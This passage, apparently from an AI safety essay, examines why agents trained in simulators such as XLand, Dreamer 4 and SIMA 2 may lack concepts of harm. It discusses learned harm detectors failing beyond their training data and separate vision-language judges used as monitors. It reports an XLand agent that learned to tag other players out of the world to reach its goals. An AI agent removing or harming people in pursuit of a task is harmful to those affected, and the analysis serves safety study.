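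Learned substitutes can work somewhat beyond their training data, so the premise is too strong if it means that they always fail there. The safety concern only requires that nobody can yet predict how far beyond its training data a particular harm detector will work, and that an agent that explores widely is likely to find situations where the detector fails.

### Harm without human text

A vision-language model, the most promising substitute for a simulator's labels, learns its concepts of harm from images and text that people produced. This material can mislead, as the audit of CLIP's danger scores found, but it contains a lot of information about what people want to avoid. An agent trained only in simulation would lack that information. This is an inference from how the agents learn, and the experiments on SIMA 2, Dreamer 4 and XLand did not test it.

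XLand illustrates what such an agent might learn instead. Players there can carry a tagging gadget that removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, after which the target reappears where it started. Stooke and colleagues report that their agent learned to tag any player who was holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player intended. This is sensible in XLand, but nothing in the agent's experience would teach it that removing someone could be permanent, or that the other player might mind.

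Better simulators could include injuries and objects that stay broken, and an agent trained in them might learn to predict such damage very accurately. It would still have no reason to treat a broken vase differently from a broken twig, because the difference depends on what the vase means to its owner. A cost signal could teach it that difference for vases, but someone would have to provide one for every other object that people value.

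SIMA 2 is in a better position because it started as Gemini, but further training can erode what a model knows. After its training on games, SIMA 2's scores were about 8% lower than the original model's on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science. None of these benchmarks measures whether it still recognises harm.

A designer could also leave the agent unchanged and add a separate vision-language model, with concepts the agent lacks, to judge the agent's behaviour. During training, this model could penalise the agent for breaking a vase, much as a simulator's cost signal would. But if the agent's encoder had never learned to represent the vase, the penalty would seem random to the agent, and it could not learn what to avoid.
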